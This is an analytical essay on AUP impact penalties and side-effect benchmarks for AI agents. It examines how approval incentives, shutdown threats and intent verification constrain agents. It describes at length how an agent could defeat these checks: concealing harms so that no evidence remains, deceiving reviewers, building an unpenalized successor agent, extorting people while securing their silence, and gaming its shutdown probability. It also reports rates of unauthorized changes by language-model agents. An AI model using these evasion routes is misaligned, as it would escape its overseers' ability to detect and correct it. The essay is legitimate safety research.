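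The single goal was also less arbitrary than the goals in the grid worlds, because the autoencoder had learned to summarize how the agent's observations varied. The researchers also tried a more arbitrary goal, a random weighted sum of the cells in a simplified image. The penalty using this goal removed 48 percent of the side effects in the levels with yellow cells, but only slightly reduced them in the other tasks. So how a designer generates random goals affects what the penalty protects, even if the method uses no information about people.

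Human preferences entered SafeLife through the scoring, because the researchers chose to treat green cells as valuable. A different colour might have given AUP a better or worse result. They also mostly tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on. In separate trials with a new level for every run, some versions of AUP still disturbed fewer green cells without losing reward. But the penalty remained hard to tune, and with a high enough coefficient the agent stopped moving. AUP usefully reduced ordinary damage, but an agent that still causes 39 or 63 percent of the side effects can't be relied on to avoid every catastrophe.

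### Side effects of language-model agents

More recent tests involve language models that can send emails, edit files and operate software. In these tests, the change people object to is often tiny. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a test with 201 office tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two messages with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means. Forwarding either message changes the world by about the same amount, so a value-agnostic penalty provides little basis for distinguishing the right one from the wrong one.

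SABench judges side effects by whether the user authorized them, not by their size. Each task lists the authorized changes, and a program checks every change the agent makes against that list. Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, agents made an unauthorized change 15.2 percent of the time. On ambiguous requests the figure was 38.8 percent, although the models had instructions to ask for clarification. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 percent still included an unauthorized change. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

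In *SEAM* (2026), the agent can recognize the harm only by combining two harmless-looking facts about people's allergies, medicines or other everyday circumstances. This closely resembles Armstrong's bucket example. For instance, ordering a peanut dessert is the same act whether or not a guest is allergic, so the agent has to know about the allergy to tell that the order is harmful.

Such harms are hard to list in advance. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends checking the full record of what an agent did for unrequested effects, such as extra items in a shopping cart, and weighting each by its seriousness. In checks on some of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could make progress on long tasks but often caused harmful side effects.

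These tests measure side effects without penalizing them. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) includes an explicit penalty, in an experiment where language-model agents grant each other favours that may harm an absent team. In cases designed as traps, penalizing harmful favours reduced their share from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 percent of favours instead of 77.5 percent. Automatic feedback that identified the code responsible for failed tests worked better, because it let the agents find a safer way to help. It reduced the harmful share to 20.7 percent, while the agents granted 87 percent of favours.

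That penalty concerns harm to a particular group, while AUP's concerns the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also emphasizes this difference. Its method first requires the agent's behaviour to be acceptable for the one it looks after, and only then lets the agent choose between the remaining options.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a method closer to AUP. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a collection with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each possible action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. As in AUP, the penalty was the total difference between an action's scores and those of a baseline action.

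In one game, without a penalty, Sonnet had a violation rate of 21.5 percent and an average reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 15 percent, the violation rate fell to 12.7 percent and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5 percent, the violation rate fell to 6.2 percent, but the reward also fell, to 39.5. In a second game, a target of 10 percent reduced the violation rate from 30 to 8.2 percent and kept 76 percent of the reward. So AUP's way of adding up differences can restrain a language model, sometimes with little loss of reward. But people chose the five qualities to score and defined what counted as a violation. The games also had no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations.

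The same researchers compared their self-adjusting method with fixed-coefficient AUP in a grid world where an agent has to cross land inhabited by eight species, plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both methods used auxiliary goals about avoiding harm to each species, so this wasn't a test of random goals either. In the summer example, AUP did more harm (88 against 61) and spent longer waiting. In winter it did less harm (19 against 55) but visited only 19 squares instead of 36. The researchers considered the self-adjusting method's extra harm in winter a correct trade-off, which is a judgement about how much the animals matter compared with the task.

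If designers have to supply some preferences, it matters whether Armstrong is right that partial ones are enough. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) offers some evidence that he is. Language models tried a grid world where they could push a box irreversibly into a corner, and their only safety feedback was a one-bit warning when they did something dangerous. Over three rounds of three attempts each, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash learned to take the safe detour. When the models weren't shown the warnings, step-by-step reasoning didn't help, and both typically triggered three per attempt.

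This is very little information about what people want, but it was enough in that world. However, the models' rule was that certain squares were dangerous to enter from the north, which wouldn't help them protect a vase elsewhere. Kovalenko and Redchych found a similar limit when they trained small language models to ask for confirmation before using a destructive tool. The models became much more careful with the tools they had trained on, but the habit carried over only partly to a simulated shop with unfamiliar tools. Adding the labels to the new tools' descriptions helped only a little.

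## How the threat of shutdown brings human approval into the penalty

With random auxiliary goals, the penalty for spilling Armstrong's bucket was the same whether it held tap water or water with sentimental value. The penalties can differ if the bucket's owner can switch the robot off and would do so only if it spilled the sentimental water. Once off, the robot couldn't achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so a robot that foresaw her reaction would expect a much larger penalty for that spill. Turner called this an approval incentive. It lets people's objections change the penalty even though the formula doesn't refer to what people want.

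### Shutdown makes every goal unattainable

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an agent receives no further observations after people shut it down, and every goal gives an empty record a score of zero. The attainable utility of every goal is therefore zero after shutdown. If the penalty covers thirty goals, making one unattainable adds little to it, but shutdown makes all thirty unattainable. This makes the penalty unusually sensitive to anything that changes the chance of shutdown.

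Turner illustrated this with a robot in the leftmost of three squares. It has three equally weighted auxiliary goals, one for standing in each square, and a person nearby is 95 percent likely to switch it off. With the same budget and unit as in the asteroid example, disabling the switch has a scaled penalty of 1.9, so the robot doesn't disable it. Shutting itself down would give up a 5 percent chance of staying on and have a scaled penalty of 0.1.

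The penalty depends on what the robot currently predicts. In another version of the example, the robot is already in the square where it earns its task reward, and it initially predicts a 0.1 percent chance that the person will switch it off. Disabling the switch would have a scaled penalty of 0.002, but removing such a small risk is worth at most 0.001, so the robot does nothing. When it then sees the person getting the switch ready, it expects to be off soon if it does nothing. The penalty for interfering therefore rises to about 1.9, and the robot still does nothing. If AUP had kept the original forecast as its baseline, the robot might have had a reason to resist, because in that forecast it stayed on.

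### Making disapproval count

In these examples, the person's decision does not depend on how the robot behaves. To make shutdown a response to bad behaviour, people have to commit in advance to how they will use the switch. Turner proposed that they promise to leave the agent on until they observe bad behaviour, the epoch ends, or the agent reports that its unit of impact has fallen to zero. An agent that believes this promise expects to stay on if it does nothing. If it thinks people would object to an action, it expects that action to make shutdown more likely, so the penalty rises.

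The agent works out the penalty before it acts, by imagining that it takes the action and then waits out the plan. During that imagined wait, people may discover what it did and switch it off, and the agent does nothing to stop them. People's disapproval can therefore influence the agent without anyone pressing the switch or listing forbidden acts. An agent with a good model of people could predict that the owner would be upset about the sentimental water even if she had never mentioned the bucket. Turner expected the result to be "a limited degree of value awareness".

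To see how strong the incentive is, suppose that the attainable utilities of a robot's auxiliary goals sum to 1.60 while it is running and to 0 after shutdown. The unit of impact is 0.004 and the budget is 5 units, so the robot divides each raw penalty by 0.02. If an action changes the chance of shutdown by $\Delta p$ and affects nothing else the robot can do, then

$$\text{scaled penalty} = \frac{1.60 \times |\Delta p|}{5 \times 0.004} = 80\,|\Delta p|$$

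Each percentage point that an action adds to the chance of shutdown adds 0.8 to its scaled penalty. An action that adds 2 percentage points has a scaled penalty of 1.6, so the robot would never choose it. The table compares this result with those for other actions and for a budget ten times as large.

| What the robot does | Change in the chance of shutdown | Scaled penalty, budget of 5 | Scaled penalty, budget of 50 |
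|---|---|---|---|
| A serious harm that people would probably notice | +50 points | 40 | 4 |
| Something people mildly dislike | +2 points | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Something that pleases people | −2 points | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| A harm that people would notice one time in a thousand | +0.1 points | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| A harmless job with thirteen steps | 0.1 points up or down at each step | 1.04 | 0.104 |

The robot rejects anything that changes the chance of shutdown by more than 1.25 percentage points with the smaller budget, or 12.5 points with the larger one. Designers who slowly raise the budget until the robot becomes useful therefore also weaken the approval incentive.

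The incentive is weaker still in the 2019 version of AUP if the designer scales the penalty by the sum of the auxiliary Q-values. The raw penalty for a 2-point rise in the risk of shutdown is 0.032. Dividing it by that sum, 1.60, gives 0.02, which the designer then multiplies by the coefficient $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the robot would accept the higher risk for any gain in reward above 0.02. To match the first robot's penalty of 1.6, $\lambda$ would have to be 80.

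### Harms that people miss or tolerate

If people would notice a harm only one time in a thousand, but would then certainly shut the robot down, the scaled penalty is 0.08. A robot that could improve its task score by 0.1 by causing the harm would go ahead. The severity of the harm affects the penalty only if it makes people more likely to notice or respond, or changes what the robot itself can do.

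Turner saw this limit, writing that an AUP agent will have small, bad impacts only if it is "practically sure we won't find out". The risk of being found out would deter a clumsy agent from most harms, but a very capable one might often be that sure, because it could predict what its overseers would check. The robot at the chemical plant, for example, might expect people to trace a sudden mass poisoning back to its waste, but not a slow rise in illness over many years.

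The penalty does discourage some cover-ups. Suppose the robot has already dumped its waste and now expects a 50 percent chance of shutdown. Destroying the evidence would reduce that chance to almost zero, so the scaled penalty for doing so would be about 40. But this protection applies only to hiding a harm afterwards. If the robot chooses a method that leaves no evidence, the chance of shutdown never rises, so there is no later drop to penalize. Turner listed concealment among the tactics that might defeat the penalty, and relied mainly on intent verification to prevent it.

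People also have to act on what they find. If the operators of a profitable plant learn about the pollution but keep the robot running, their disapproval adds nothing to the penalty. The people downstream may object much more strongly, but they can't turn the robot off. Disapproval affects the penalty only when it comes from someone who can turn the agent off and who objects strongly enough to do it.

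The penalty can also miss a harm that people discover late. The agent simulates waiting only until the end of its plan. After that, attainable utility measures how well it could pursue each goal if it did its best, which might include avoiding shutdown. Turner noted that the penalty captures less long-term impact as the epoch nears its end, so the agent might delay actions with delayed effects until then. He considered using the approval incentive to fix this as well, by having people commit to shutting down any agent that sits idle for a long time and then resumes acting. He left open how far to trust that reasoning.

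The incentive also depends on the agent expecting a good chance of staying on if it behaves well. If a robot is 99.9 percent sure that people will shut it down tonight for an upgrade, even the worst behaviour can raise that chance by only 0.1 percentage points, which gives a scaled penalty of 0.08. Under Turner's safeguard, if the agent is certain that it will be off by the end of the epoch whatever it does, its long-term unit of impact becomes zero and it stops acting. But a 0.1 percent chance of staying on is enough to keep the safeguard from applying. People can avoid the problem by keeping their promise to leave a well-behaved agent on, though that may mean running a robot they no longer need.

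### No reward for pleasing people

Because AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, it also discourages the agent from making shutdown less likely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that people will retire a disappointing robot, and a small favour would reduce that chance to 8 percent. The scaled penalty for the favour is 1.6, the same as for an annoyance that raises the chance by a similar amount.

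An advantage of this penalty is that the robot gains nothing from flattering its operators or deceiving them into keeping it. But the penalty is just as large if the robot changes their minds by doing better work. To treat the two cases differently, the robot would need to know which kinds of influence its operators would accept.

Shah raised the related objection that if an impact measure penalized any change in what people can achieve, "the AI would never help us do anything". He expected the same problem with AUP to the extent that the agent's abilities stand in for people's. Turner answered that Shah might be overlooking an asymmetry that comes from approval.

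The formula is symmetric, so any asymmetry has to come from people's behaviour. Their threat of shutdown can create one. If the chance of shutdown is almost zero when the agent does nothing, a harmful action can raise it a great deal, but a helpful one can hardly lower it. Only harmful actions then carry an extra penalty. The asymmetry is weaker if people are already considering shutting the agent down, because helpful actions can then lower the chance that they will.

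The incentive created by this asymmetry can steer an agent away from bad ways of pursuing its goal, but even at its strongest it gives the agent no positive reason to help. A robot that knows people would like the kitchen clean will clean it only if its primary goal rewards cleaning. Getting an agent to do something its goal never rewards would take an additional mechanism. Turner suspected that designers could develop the incentive further, "possibly to the point of coercing generic reward functions into desirable behavior", and promised to say more in a later essay.

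### When harmless actions change the chance of shutdown

Turner expected most actions to change the chance of shutdown at least slightly, if only because the agent's predictions are noisy. These changes add up over a long plan because AUP sums their absolute values, so a rise at one step doesn't cancel a fall at the next. The harmless job in the table has thirteen steps, each of which moves the agent's estimate up or down by 0.1 percentage points, for a total penalty of 1.04. The robot would never start the job, although it might commit a single hidden harm for a penalty of 0.08.

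Dividing by the unit of impact doesn't correct for this, because Turner based the unit on the immediate penalty, which the agent calculates before people have had time to react. The unit therefore leaves out later changes in the chance of shutdown, even though the penalties it scales include them. He listed this noise among AUP's possible flaws. A larger budget would let the robot do the job but reduce the penalty for the hidden harm by the same factor.

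Shah raised the possibility that every action other than doing nothing makes people slightly more likely to turn the agent off. Turner said this might be true and that he kept changing his mind about whether it was bad. He imagined a desirable action that the agent would choose if not for random noise about approval. He argued that the more people approve of the action, the closer the average noise is to zero, and the more likely the agent is to take it. If approval reduced the change at each of the thirteen steps to 0.01 points, the job's total penalty would be 0.104, and the robot would probably do it.

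This would be a side benefit, since it would favour jobs that people clearly endorse. But it works only if approval makes the agent's predictions less noisy, and people have no opinion about most of the small movements that make up a job, such as a robot turning left at a table. Turner conceded that the rule might be too restrictive but said he didn't yet know whether it was.

### Extortion

Wei Dai posed the hardest test of the approval incentive in the discussion of Turner's desired properties. He asked whether impact measures could stop an AI system from deliberately causing extreme suffering as part of bargaining or extortion. As in his example of simulated minds, carrying out the threat might change the physical world very little.

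Turner thought AUP would help prevent extortion, partly because it limits how much an agent tries to achieve. His main argument was that the agent would avoid anything that substantially changed the chance of people keeping it on, so it would have to be extremely sure of keeping the extortion secret. But extortion requires telling the victims, and if they also control the off-switch, the agent can't hide it from them.

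Wei Dai replied that the agent could extort a different group of people and make their silence part of the demand, so that nobody who controlled the switch would find out. Alternatively, it could extort its own operators and demand that they leave it on until the time they had already planned to turn it off, so the chance of shutdown would stay about the same. He added that extortion might be the lowest-impact way to achieve some of the goals people give an agent.

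Turner answered that threatening the operators would carry a large penalty. To calculate the penalty, the agent imagines making the threat and then doing nothing for the rest of the epoch. He argued that people would be able to tell that the threat was the last action in the plan, so it wouldn't be credible and they could safely switch the agent off.

This answer works if the threat depends on something the agent would have to do later. It is less convincing if the agent has already started a program that will simulate suffering unless people comply. The operators would then have a reason to leave the agent on even while it did nothing. The answer also assumes the operators would realize the agent was going to stop, which people facing a threat might not want to rely on.

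Turner's reply about other victims was less specific. He said it depended on what the extortion was for, and that AUP would penalize it if the agent gained power from it. This covers an agent that extorts money or access to computers, but it doesn't clearly cover one that extorts a small favour for its task, such as a signature on a form, because the signature may leave the agent able to do little more than before. If the victims were frightened enough that the operators would learn of the threat only one time in a thousand, the scaled penalty from approval would be 0.08 with the smaller budget. Turner was "broadly suspicious" of the idea that an AUP agent would choose such an extreme plan, but that is an intuition about how the agent would behave, and Wei Dai said he had no good intuitions about that.

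Turner and Wei Dai also disagreed about whether an impact measure should protect against temporary harms. Turner described this protection as a bonus, not the main purpose. Wei Dai answered that people usually present impact measures as a way to avoid negative side effects, and that suffering is a negative side effect even if it ends. He asked for examples of real goals and what an AUP agent would do to achieve them. Turner said he was working on a long series that would set out his intuitions and assumptions.

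### How much of what people want it captures

Shah was "pretty happy" with the approval incentive. He wanted an agent that could do the things it knew people wanted, and he thought approval might capture a good portion of that. But he wasn't convinced, because its effect "depends a lot on the environment" and it covers only part of what people want.

In the chemical plant example, the penalty depends heavily on the environment. If inspectors test the river every day and dumping the waste would raise the chance of shutdown by 50 percentage points, the scaled penalty is 40. If there are no inspections and dumping would raise that chance by only 0.1 points, the penalty is 0.08, five hundred times smaller, even though people mind the poisoned river just as much. The incentive also works only while people can still switch the agent off. AUP's penalty on gaining power is supposed to preserve that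 ability, so an agent that finds a way around that penalty may also escape the pressure to behave acceptably.

Shah pointed out that the incentive doesn't cover disasters the agent doesn't cause. Besides the asteroid, he imagined hostile aliens about to take over the AI system itself.

People can't fix this by threatening to shut the agent down unless it helps. Suppose the operators announce that they will switch it off if it does nothing about the asteroid, so the predicted result of doing nothing is now certain shutdown. If deflecting the asteroid would guarantee that the agent keeps running, then deflecting it changes the chance of shutdown by 100 percentage points and has a scaled penalty of 80, so the threat has made the agent even less willing to act.

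## Intent verification and whose intent it checks

An AUP agent maximizes its task score minus a penalty, so it gains as much from lowering the penalty as from doing the task better. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several ways the agent might lower the penalty without reducing the harm. It might arrange its own observations so that its other abilities appear unchanged, set events in motion early that cancel the penalty for a later step, or delay effects until after the measuring period. It might also restrain people or hide what it is doing, because their reactions can add to the penalty. Turner expected there were more ways.

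His remedy was intent verification, a separate rule against steps that don't help with the task. He called it "the most likely path to a formal knockdown argument" that AUP avoids the known failures of impact measures. He explained in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that he left another safeguard out of the proposal because intent verification seemed to make it unnecessary.

### The rule

Turner reasoned that an agent working towards a goal should take only actions that make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Otherwise it would do nothing. Writing $u_A$ for the primary goal, $h$ for the history so far and $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, an action $a$ passes the check if

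$$Q_{u_A}(h\,a) > Q_{u_A}(h\,\varnothing)$$

Intent verification compares the primary goal's attainable utility after the action with its attainable utility after inaction. An action that fails this check receives a flat penalty of 1.01, so one failing step rules out the whole plan.

The robot with the box can earn 0.735 by the straight six-step route, or 0.698 if it waits one step first. If it steps forward, it can still earn 0.735, so the step passes. If it instead spends the step adjusting a sensor to lower its penalty, it still has six steps to go and can earn at most 0.698, the same as if it had waited, so the adjustment fails.

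Stuart Armstrong showed how much might depend on this rule. AUP defines its goals over records of actions and observations. Suppose two first actions lead to identical observations from then on, but one does nothing and the other creates an agent that transforms the world while controlling what the first agent observes. Every goal has a mirror image that swaps the labels of the two actions and has a program of about the same length. The penalties for the two actions, summed over all computable goals, are therefore nearly equal. Turner replied that this was the first failure on his list, and that many of the steps needed for such a scheme would fail the check.

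Intent verification is not enough for safe AGI on its own, though one commenter on a later version of AUP suggested it might be. Every step that a paperclip maximizer takes towards covering the Earth with factories makes paperclips more attainable, so every step passes the check. Turner needed the impact penalty to stop large-scale actions like these, and intent verification to stop strange actions that a plain maximizer wouldn't take.

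### Useful steps that fail

To avoid the vase, the robot has to step sideways, which makes the whole trip eight steps long and earns a reward of 0.663. Waiting for a step and then walking straight through the vase would earn 0.698, so the sidestep fails the check. If the impact penalty also deters the robot from breaking the vase, the robot never delivers the box. The check rules out the detour that impact penalties were meant to encourage because $Q_{u_A}$ is calculated as if the robot will pursue only the task after that step.

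Armstrong generalized this objection. He argued that if a designer divides actions finely enough, any policy that isn't optimal for the primary goal includes steps that make the goal less attainable, so the check can't distinguish restraint from evasion. Turner answered that some suboptimal steps, such as making one paperclip, are still better than doing nothing, and that there should be gentle plans made up of such steps. Armstrong then imagined a machine that takes an order for one paperclip and asks whether the customer is sure they don't want more. Confirming the order gives up the chance to order a great many, which waiting would preserve.

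Turner's answer works when the agent can make paperclips one at a time, since making each one leaves the rest possible. It doesn't work when restraint means committing to less or taking a longer route. Turner said it was an open question to what extent gentle plans pass the check, and he invited suggestions for relaxing it.

Intent verification also has trouble with tasks that can wait. Suppose a job takes four steps and the robot has ten. At first, waiting a step does no harm, so starting now makes the goal no more attainable than waiting does, and the first step fails the check. The robot has to stand idle for six steps and start on the seventh, its last chance to finish in time. A commenter worked out that the agent would always wait until the last moment if it knew exactly how a predictable environment worked. Turner agreed but didn't expect this to be common. He is probably right, because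 a little uncertainty removes the problem. If the robot's battery has a 1 percent chance of dying at each step, the chance of finishing is 96.1 percent if the robot starts now and 95.1 percent if it waits a step, so the first step passes the check.

Turner accepted that the rule might be too strict and preferred that to one that was too lax. Relaxing it isn't simple. If a designer compared each step with never acting, the detour round the vase would pass, since 0.663 is more than zero, but so would the sensor adjustment.

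### Steps that help only a little

The rule also depends on how finely the designer divides the agent's actions. If "go to the store and buy food" is a single action, it can include an evasion and still serve the goal overall. For agents with such coarse actions, Turner suggested allowing only inaction or the action that a plain maximizer would choose. The agent would then follow the best plan for its goal until the impact became too large. In Armstrong's scheme, the first action creates an agent that transforms the world. Turner argued that this would fail the check because it was less efficient than taking over the world directly, which would itself exceed the impact budget. The agent could then only remain inactive. Turner added that it didn't make much sense to use actions that coarse.

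Using finer actions doesn't settle how to treat a step that mainly helps the evasion but also slightly helps the task, because the inequality requires no minimum gain. The earlier argument about an agent that releases a hidden copy of itself left this point unresolved. The commenter who proposed the copy suggested that it could also help a tiny amount with the task. Turner replied that building it would involve steps that a plain maximizer would consider wasted, such as instructing it not to help too much. The commenter answered that the agent could instead instruct the copy to do one slightly helpful thing, in which case no step need look wasted. Turner acknowledged that he didn't know whether such plans always break down into useful and wasted steps.

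He also pointed out that an evasive step is probably less helpful than the most helpful step available. A designer could therefore require each step to be nearly the best one for the task. But the stricter this requirement is, the closer the agent must stay to the plain maximizer's plan, and the less it can detour around vases.

### When an agent can build another agent

AUP measures what one particular agent can achieve. Turner claimed in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that creating a high-impact successor is "basically just as impactful as being that successor agent." Armstrong later gave a counterexample in which a robot in a long corridor has to press a distant blue button. Alcoves along the corridor would give it the power to teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. The robot's only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting.

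With a reward of 100 for the red button and a discount factor of 0.95, the auxiliary goal is worth 85.7 when the robot is two moves from an alcove and 90.3 when it is one move away, so moving one step closer changes the value by about 4.5. If the penalty for that change is large enough, the robot stays two moves away from every alcove and zigzags along the corridor to the blue button, as its designers would want.

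Now suppose it can build a second robot. This doesn't bring the first robot nearer to an alcove, so AUP doesn't penalize it. AUP doesn't restrict what the second robot can achieve, so that robot can enter an alcove, teleport and press the blue button. The first robot does nothing from then on. AUP penalizes both gains and losses in what the first robot can achieve, but the second robot can be powerful enough to keep that constant.

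Armstrong generalized the argument in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. He claimed that under the stepwise inaction baseline, a created agent completely undermines every impact measure, including one of his own that tracked a very large number of variables. Once the created agent exists, its actions are part of what would happen if the original agent did nothing, so the baseline includes them. He also claimed that a created agent makes no difference if the baseline is inaction from the start and the measure doesn't refer to any particular agent. But AUP does refer to a particular agent, and a baseline of inaction from the start encourages offsetting.

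One participant objected that creating the second robot does incur a penalty if the first robot calculates the penalty by predicting what would happen over a long wait, since the second robot's effects would appear in that time. This is a good answer for an impact measure that tracks the state of the world. It is weaker for AUP, which counts the second robot's actions only if they change what the first robot can do.

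Intent verification stops the first robot in Armstrong's corridor from building the second, but it has a serious drawback because it also blocks the first robot from walking toward the blue button without building anything. The quickest way to the button is to teleport through the nearest alcove. A step spent building leaves the first robot two moves from that alcove, just as waiting would, so building fails the check as long as the second robot wouldn't reach the button any sooner. A step along the corridor also leaves the first robot two moves from an alcove, so walking fails too, at least until the button is so near that walking is quicker than teleporting.

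If the second robot could finish the job sooner than the first could alone, the steps to build it would pass the check, since a plain maximizer would also take them. Turner had noted that creating agents with one's own goals is useful for almost any goal, and hoped this would make the penalty large enough that an AUP agent would do the job itself. In the corridor, however, building the second robot incurs no impact penalty, so the check doesn't solve the general problem.

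Turner called an agent's ability to make its measured power diverge from its actual power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement," but he thought the problem came from a design choice, not from the difficulty of specifying values. If he was right, someone might fix it without learning anything about human preferences, for example by finding a way to measure the power of everything the agent sets in motion.

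### The agent's goal and what people intend

Intent verification checks whether each step is one that a plain maximizer of the agent's primary goal might take. It doesn't check whether the agent is doing what people intended, though the name could suggest that. If the designers left the vase out of the primary goal, the check doesn't account for it either.

Suppose the robot could spend a step putting a cushion beside the vase before squeezing past. Most owners would be glad if it did, but the cushion fails the check for the same reason as the sensor adjustment, because it lowers the penalty without advancing the delivery. The check does not distinguish the cushion, which reduces the harm, from the sensor adjustment, which only hides it.

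People's wishes can affect the check if people can switch the robot off. Turner gave the example of an agent that might crush a baby. If people would shut it down for doing so, avoiding the baby makes its goal more attainable, so that step passes. Likewise, the cushion passes if the owner would otherwise stop the robot before it delivered the box.

But deception can pass the check on the same grounds. If people would stop the robot once they discovered what it was doing, hiding its actions also makes delivery more likely. Turner was counting on the check to prevent concealment, but it does so reliably only when people's reactions wouldn't interfere with the task. The ordinary penalty still discourages a separate act of hiding, because that act changes the chance of shutdown. Neither safeguard clearly catches a robot that chooses a method that leaves no evidence. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*,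 Turner had listed as an open question whether any bad behaviour would escape both the impact penalty and the check, and this kind of secrecy appears to be one example.

Shah said he wouldn't have made his claim about the elder-care robot if he had thought that "value awareness through approval and intent verification were strong effects." He probably saw intent verification as a separate protection that would make a catastrophic plan less likely, because elsewhere in the exchange he attributed value awareness to approval alone. But he didn't explain why he mentioned it, and the sentence can also mean that both features make the agent aware of human values.

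That protection has some value when the primary goal is nearly right. An agent designing an elder-care robot couldn't spend effort on side projects that contributed nothing to the design. But if its goal was to produce the design that reviewers rated highest, misleading the reviewers would advance that goal and so pass the check. The check can reflect only the human values that the designers put into the primary goal. AUP is meant to protect people when that goal is wrong, and in that case a plain maximizer of the goal is a poor standard for the agent's behaviour.

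### Versions of AUP without the check

Turner and his co-authors didn't include intent verification in the 2019 formula or in the reward for training the 2020 SafeLife agent. When a commenter on the 2019 version described an agent that persuades its operators to run a more powerful successor, Turner referred him to the check in the longer 2018 proposal.

The experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether intent verification works, and AUP's successes in them don't depend on it. They also provide little evidence that AUP is safe without intent verification. In the 2019 grid worlds the agent could only move or stand still, so it had few ways to game the penalty and no way to build a successor. A more capable agent trained with the same formula would have many more ways to game the penalty, without the safeguard that Turner relied on most.

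Restoring the check would also conflict with Turner's later idea of penalizing an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own primary goal. Repairing a paperclip machine makes paperclips more attainable, so it would pass the check but incur the penalty. Designers who wanted to use both rules would have to decide how large an increase in attainability counts as progress on the task rather than a gain in power.

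## When a penalty counts as value learning

Shah would withdraw his objection if approval and intent verification had strong effects, but he would then consider AUP "a value learning approach, not an impact measure." Turner answered that AUP required no value-learning input. Both accepted that approval would make an AUP agent respond to some of what people want, but they disagreed about whether that counts as value learning.

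### Shah's argument in steps

Shah put the point in one sentence. Written out as an argument, it has three premises:

- AUP is both safe and useful only if approval and intent verification have strong effects.
- If they have strong effects, AUP's behaviour depends substantially on human values.
- A method whose behaviour depends substantially on human values is a value learning method.

If all three are true, AUP is either value learning or not both safe and useful.

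Shah said that strong effects would remove his objection, but he didn't rule out other ways to remove it. The stronger "only if" claim comes from his general belief that no value-free measure can be both safe and useful. Turner later conjectured that catastrophic plans need far more power than useful ones. If so, a penalty on gaining power might be enough even when nobody is watching the agent. Anyone who accepts this conjecture, and also accepts that agents rarely do serious harm without gaining power, can reject Shah's general belief.

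The second premise is doubtful for intent verification, which judges each step only by the primary goal. If AUP's safety came mostly from intent verification, AUP would depend on human values hardly more than before. The premise is more plausible for approval, and Shah wrote that approval might let AUP escape his objection "by not being objective."

Approval can strongly deter harms that people would probably notice and still have hardly any effect on hidden ones. AUP depends *substantially* on human values only if approval covers a large share of what people care about, and Shah doubted that it did.

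The last premise is the weakest, because a machine's behavior can depend on what people want without the machine learning anything about it. A lift stops when a frightened passenger presses the emergency button and would have kept going if the passenger had wanted it to, but that doesn't make it a value learner. An AUP agent does more, because it predicts the press and changes its plans beforehand. Whether that counts as value learning depends on what "learning" requires.

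### Turner's reply

In his list of desired properties for impact measures, Turner had warned that designers who based a measure substantially on value learning, "the thing that maybe fails", would run into trouble. Shah thought this warning applied to any AUP agent that was substantially aware of values through approval. He argued that the more Turner relied on approval, the less AUP met Turner's requirement that a measure be value-agnostic. Turner replied, "There is no value-learning input required."

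Turner classified AUP by what designers put into it and Shah by what affects its behaviour, and each was right by his own standard. In the pool example, nobody gives the robot data about the water's sentimental value, but the owner's feelings about the water can still change what the robot does.

But Turner's standard doesn't fit the reason for his warning. He wanted impact measures to keep working when value learning failed, and he wrote that designers should avoid "shared points of failure". An agent that receives no data about preferences may still have to guess what people will object to, and it loses some protection when it guesses wrong. At least four tests are therefore worth separating:

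- **Supplied information:** do people have to give the method information about their preferences?
- **Inference:** does the system work out what people prefer, and represent the result in a form that it uses to choose actions?
- **Dependence:** would the system behave differently if people had different values and its designers had still given it the same task?
- **Shared failure:** does the protection disappear when the system misjudges what people want?

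Turner's reply uses supplied information as the test for value learning, while Shah's argument uses dependence. Three methods that openly use human preferences show how much the results of the two tests can differ.

### Reading preferences from the state of a room

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, the robot infers Alice's reward function from the room as she left it. It then maximizes the sum

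$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda R_{\text{task}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the task. The inferred term does the job that an impact penalty does elsewhere, except that it can favour a change as well as oppose one.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with relative reachability and with a simple penalty on any departure from the initial state. In one grid world, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery within ten steps. There were two batteries before Alice arrived, but now only one is left and the train is running. A robot using this method infers that she wants the train to run, so it delivers the last battery, even when its task reward is only for reaching a door. Both penalties treat using the battery as a side effect, so a robot with either penalty lets the train stop.

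The result reverses in a room where the vase stands far from any route that Alice would have taken. Her behaviour gives almost no evidence about the vase, so the inferred penalty for breaking it is close to zero and the robot walks through it. Both impact penalties protect the vase. Oddly, the inference improves when the robot doesn't know where Alice started, because it then also considers routes on which she would have come across the vase, and it leaves the vase alone.

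### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what she wanted, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. In the paper's example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't think about lava, which the robot later encounters.

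The method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If $\tilde{w}$ stands for the weights that Alice wrote and $w^*$ for the weights she would really want, then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, w^{*\top} \tilde{\phi}\big)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ counts how much of each feature (grass, dirt and so on) the robot encounters on average when it follows the written reward in training, and $\beta$ expresses how competent the designer is. The robot combines this with its prior beliefs to get a probability for each possible $w^*$. The count for lava is zero in training, so the weight on lava drops out of the calculation and the robot's beliefs about lava stay the same.

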